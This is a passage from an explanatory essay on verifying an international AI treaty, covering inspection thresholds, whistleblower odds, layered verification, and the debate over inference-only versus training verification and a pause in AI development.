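How large a discrepancy justifies an inspection is partly a political question. Daley recalls that in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each side's number reflected how much uncertainty it would accept in return for less spying. They never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.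 The parties to an AI treaty would have to make a similar decision about how much possible hidden computation to accept when accounting for compute. A state might accept 10^24 FLOP, for example, but not 10^25.

Daley also warns that as AI improves the analysis of usage records, inspectors can detect more violations but also infer more about legitimate secret work. The inspected state then has more reason to restrict the records, which leaves the other side less certain again.

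People may be the best source on a site that appears in no records. A hidden training project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. If 200 people know about a project and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

That calculation is optimistic for a secretive state. Its employees may all face the same threats, so their decisions aren't independent, and they may not know that their work breaks a treaty. Conditions for whistleblowing are better under domestic regulation. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reported signs that protection for AI whistleblowers might attract large majorities in both US parties, though with less confidence than it reported for export controls.

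Free Times reports that RAND researchers want at least six layers of verification, including staff interviews, intelligence surveillance, and hardware and network monitoring. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also argues for layers, even though the company sells the technical part. The layers can support one another. For example, an employee can tip off inspectors about where to look. If the declared chips are accurately accounted for, a cheater has to buy hardware elsewhere, and intelligence agencies can try to detect the purchase.

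### Which to verify first, inference or training

By late 2026, researchers disagreed about which checks to build first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips do nothing except run approved, finished models. Training verification would allow some training and check that it obeys agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui sees growing interest in starting with inference-only verification. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the scenario behind the chip registry, takes this approach and would add verified training later.

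The main argument for starting with inference is simplicity. If a site may not train at all, any training there is a violation, and the verifier doesn't have to count operations or decide where one run ends and another begins. Kimpson's monitor already works this way. Zero-knowledge proofs such as FlashProve's are also far easier to apply to inference than to training. Companies that sell private AI services have commercial reasons to develop some of the technology.

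The boundary is less clear for reinforcement learning, because a developer could generate the model's attempts on approved chips, which is inference, and do the learning elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that governments could have every machine's memory wiped every few minutes, before a developer could copy a newly trained version of the model to the machines that use it. They could also recompute outputs and check them strictly enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of the outputs' capacity for hidden messages, so that a developer couldn't smuggle out the attempts.

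The essay's author guesses that either measure would make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that finding a workaround would take at least a year unless AI greatly sped up the research. That delay would give governments time to improve their checks. However, the wipes are far from ready. In Amodo's initial test, a verifiable wipe of one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

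A more drastic version would change the chips themselves. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, for a pause of about ten years. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explains the idea. The new chips would restrict operations that training needs, and manufacturers could also limit them to approved models. A missing inference-only chip would matter much less than a missing H100. But the millions of chips already in use could still train models, so the registry would have to cover those for years.

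Lui objects to committing most of the technical and political effort to a single approach. She sees some use in inference-only verification, and she doesn't want researchers to go straight to training verification. She grants that training verification is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

Governments and companies may never accept a complete stop to AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in late November 2026 that a pause was infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. People therefore disagree about verification partly because they disagree about policy. Inference-only checks are enough to verify a pause, but slowing development requires some way to measure training.

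Supporters of a pause can answer that inference checks would make it much cheaper. David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he isn't an expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working inference checks, the data centres could reopen and serve customers. But if training verification takes three years or more to develop and nobody begins until the pause is in place, governments may have to choose between extending the pause and letting training resume without good checks.

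Inference-only verification isn't enough for existing laws, because they allow training above their thresholds and regulators need to know how much took place. Regulators could still use inference checks to decide which sites to audit in detail. A data centre that only serves finished models could accept a sensor on its power cables and random memory challenges instead of a detailed audit of its utilisation. Auditors could then concentrate on the few sites whose operators declare training.
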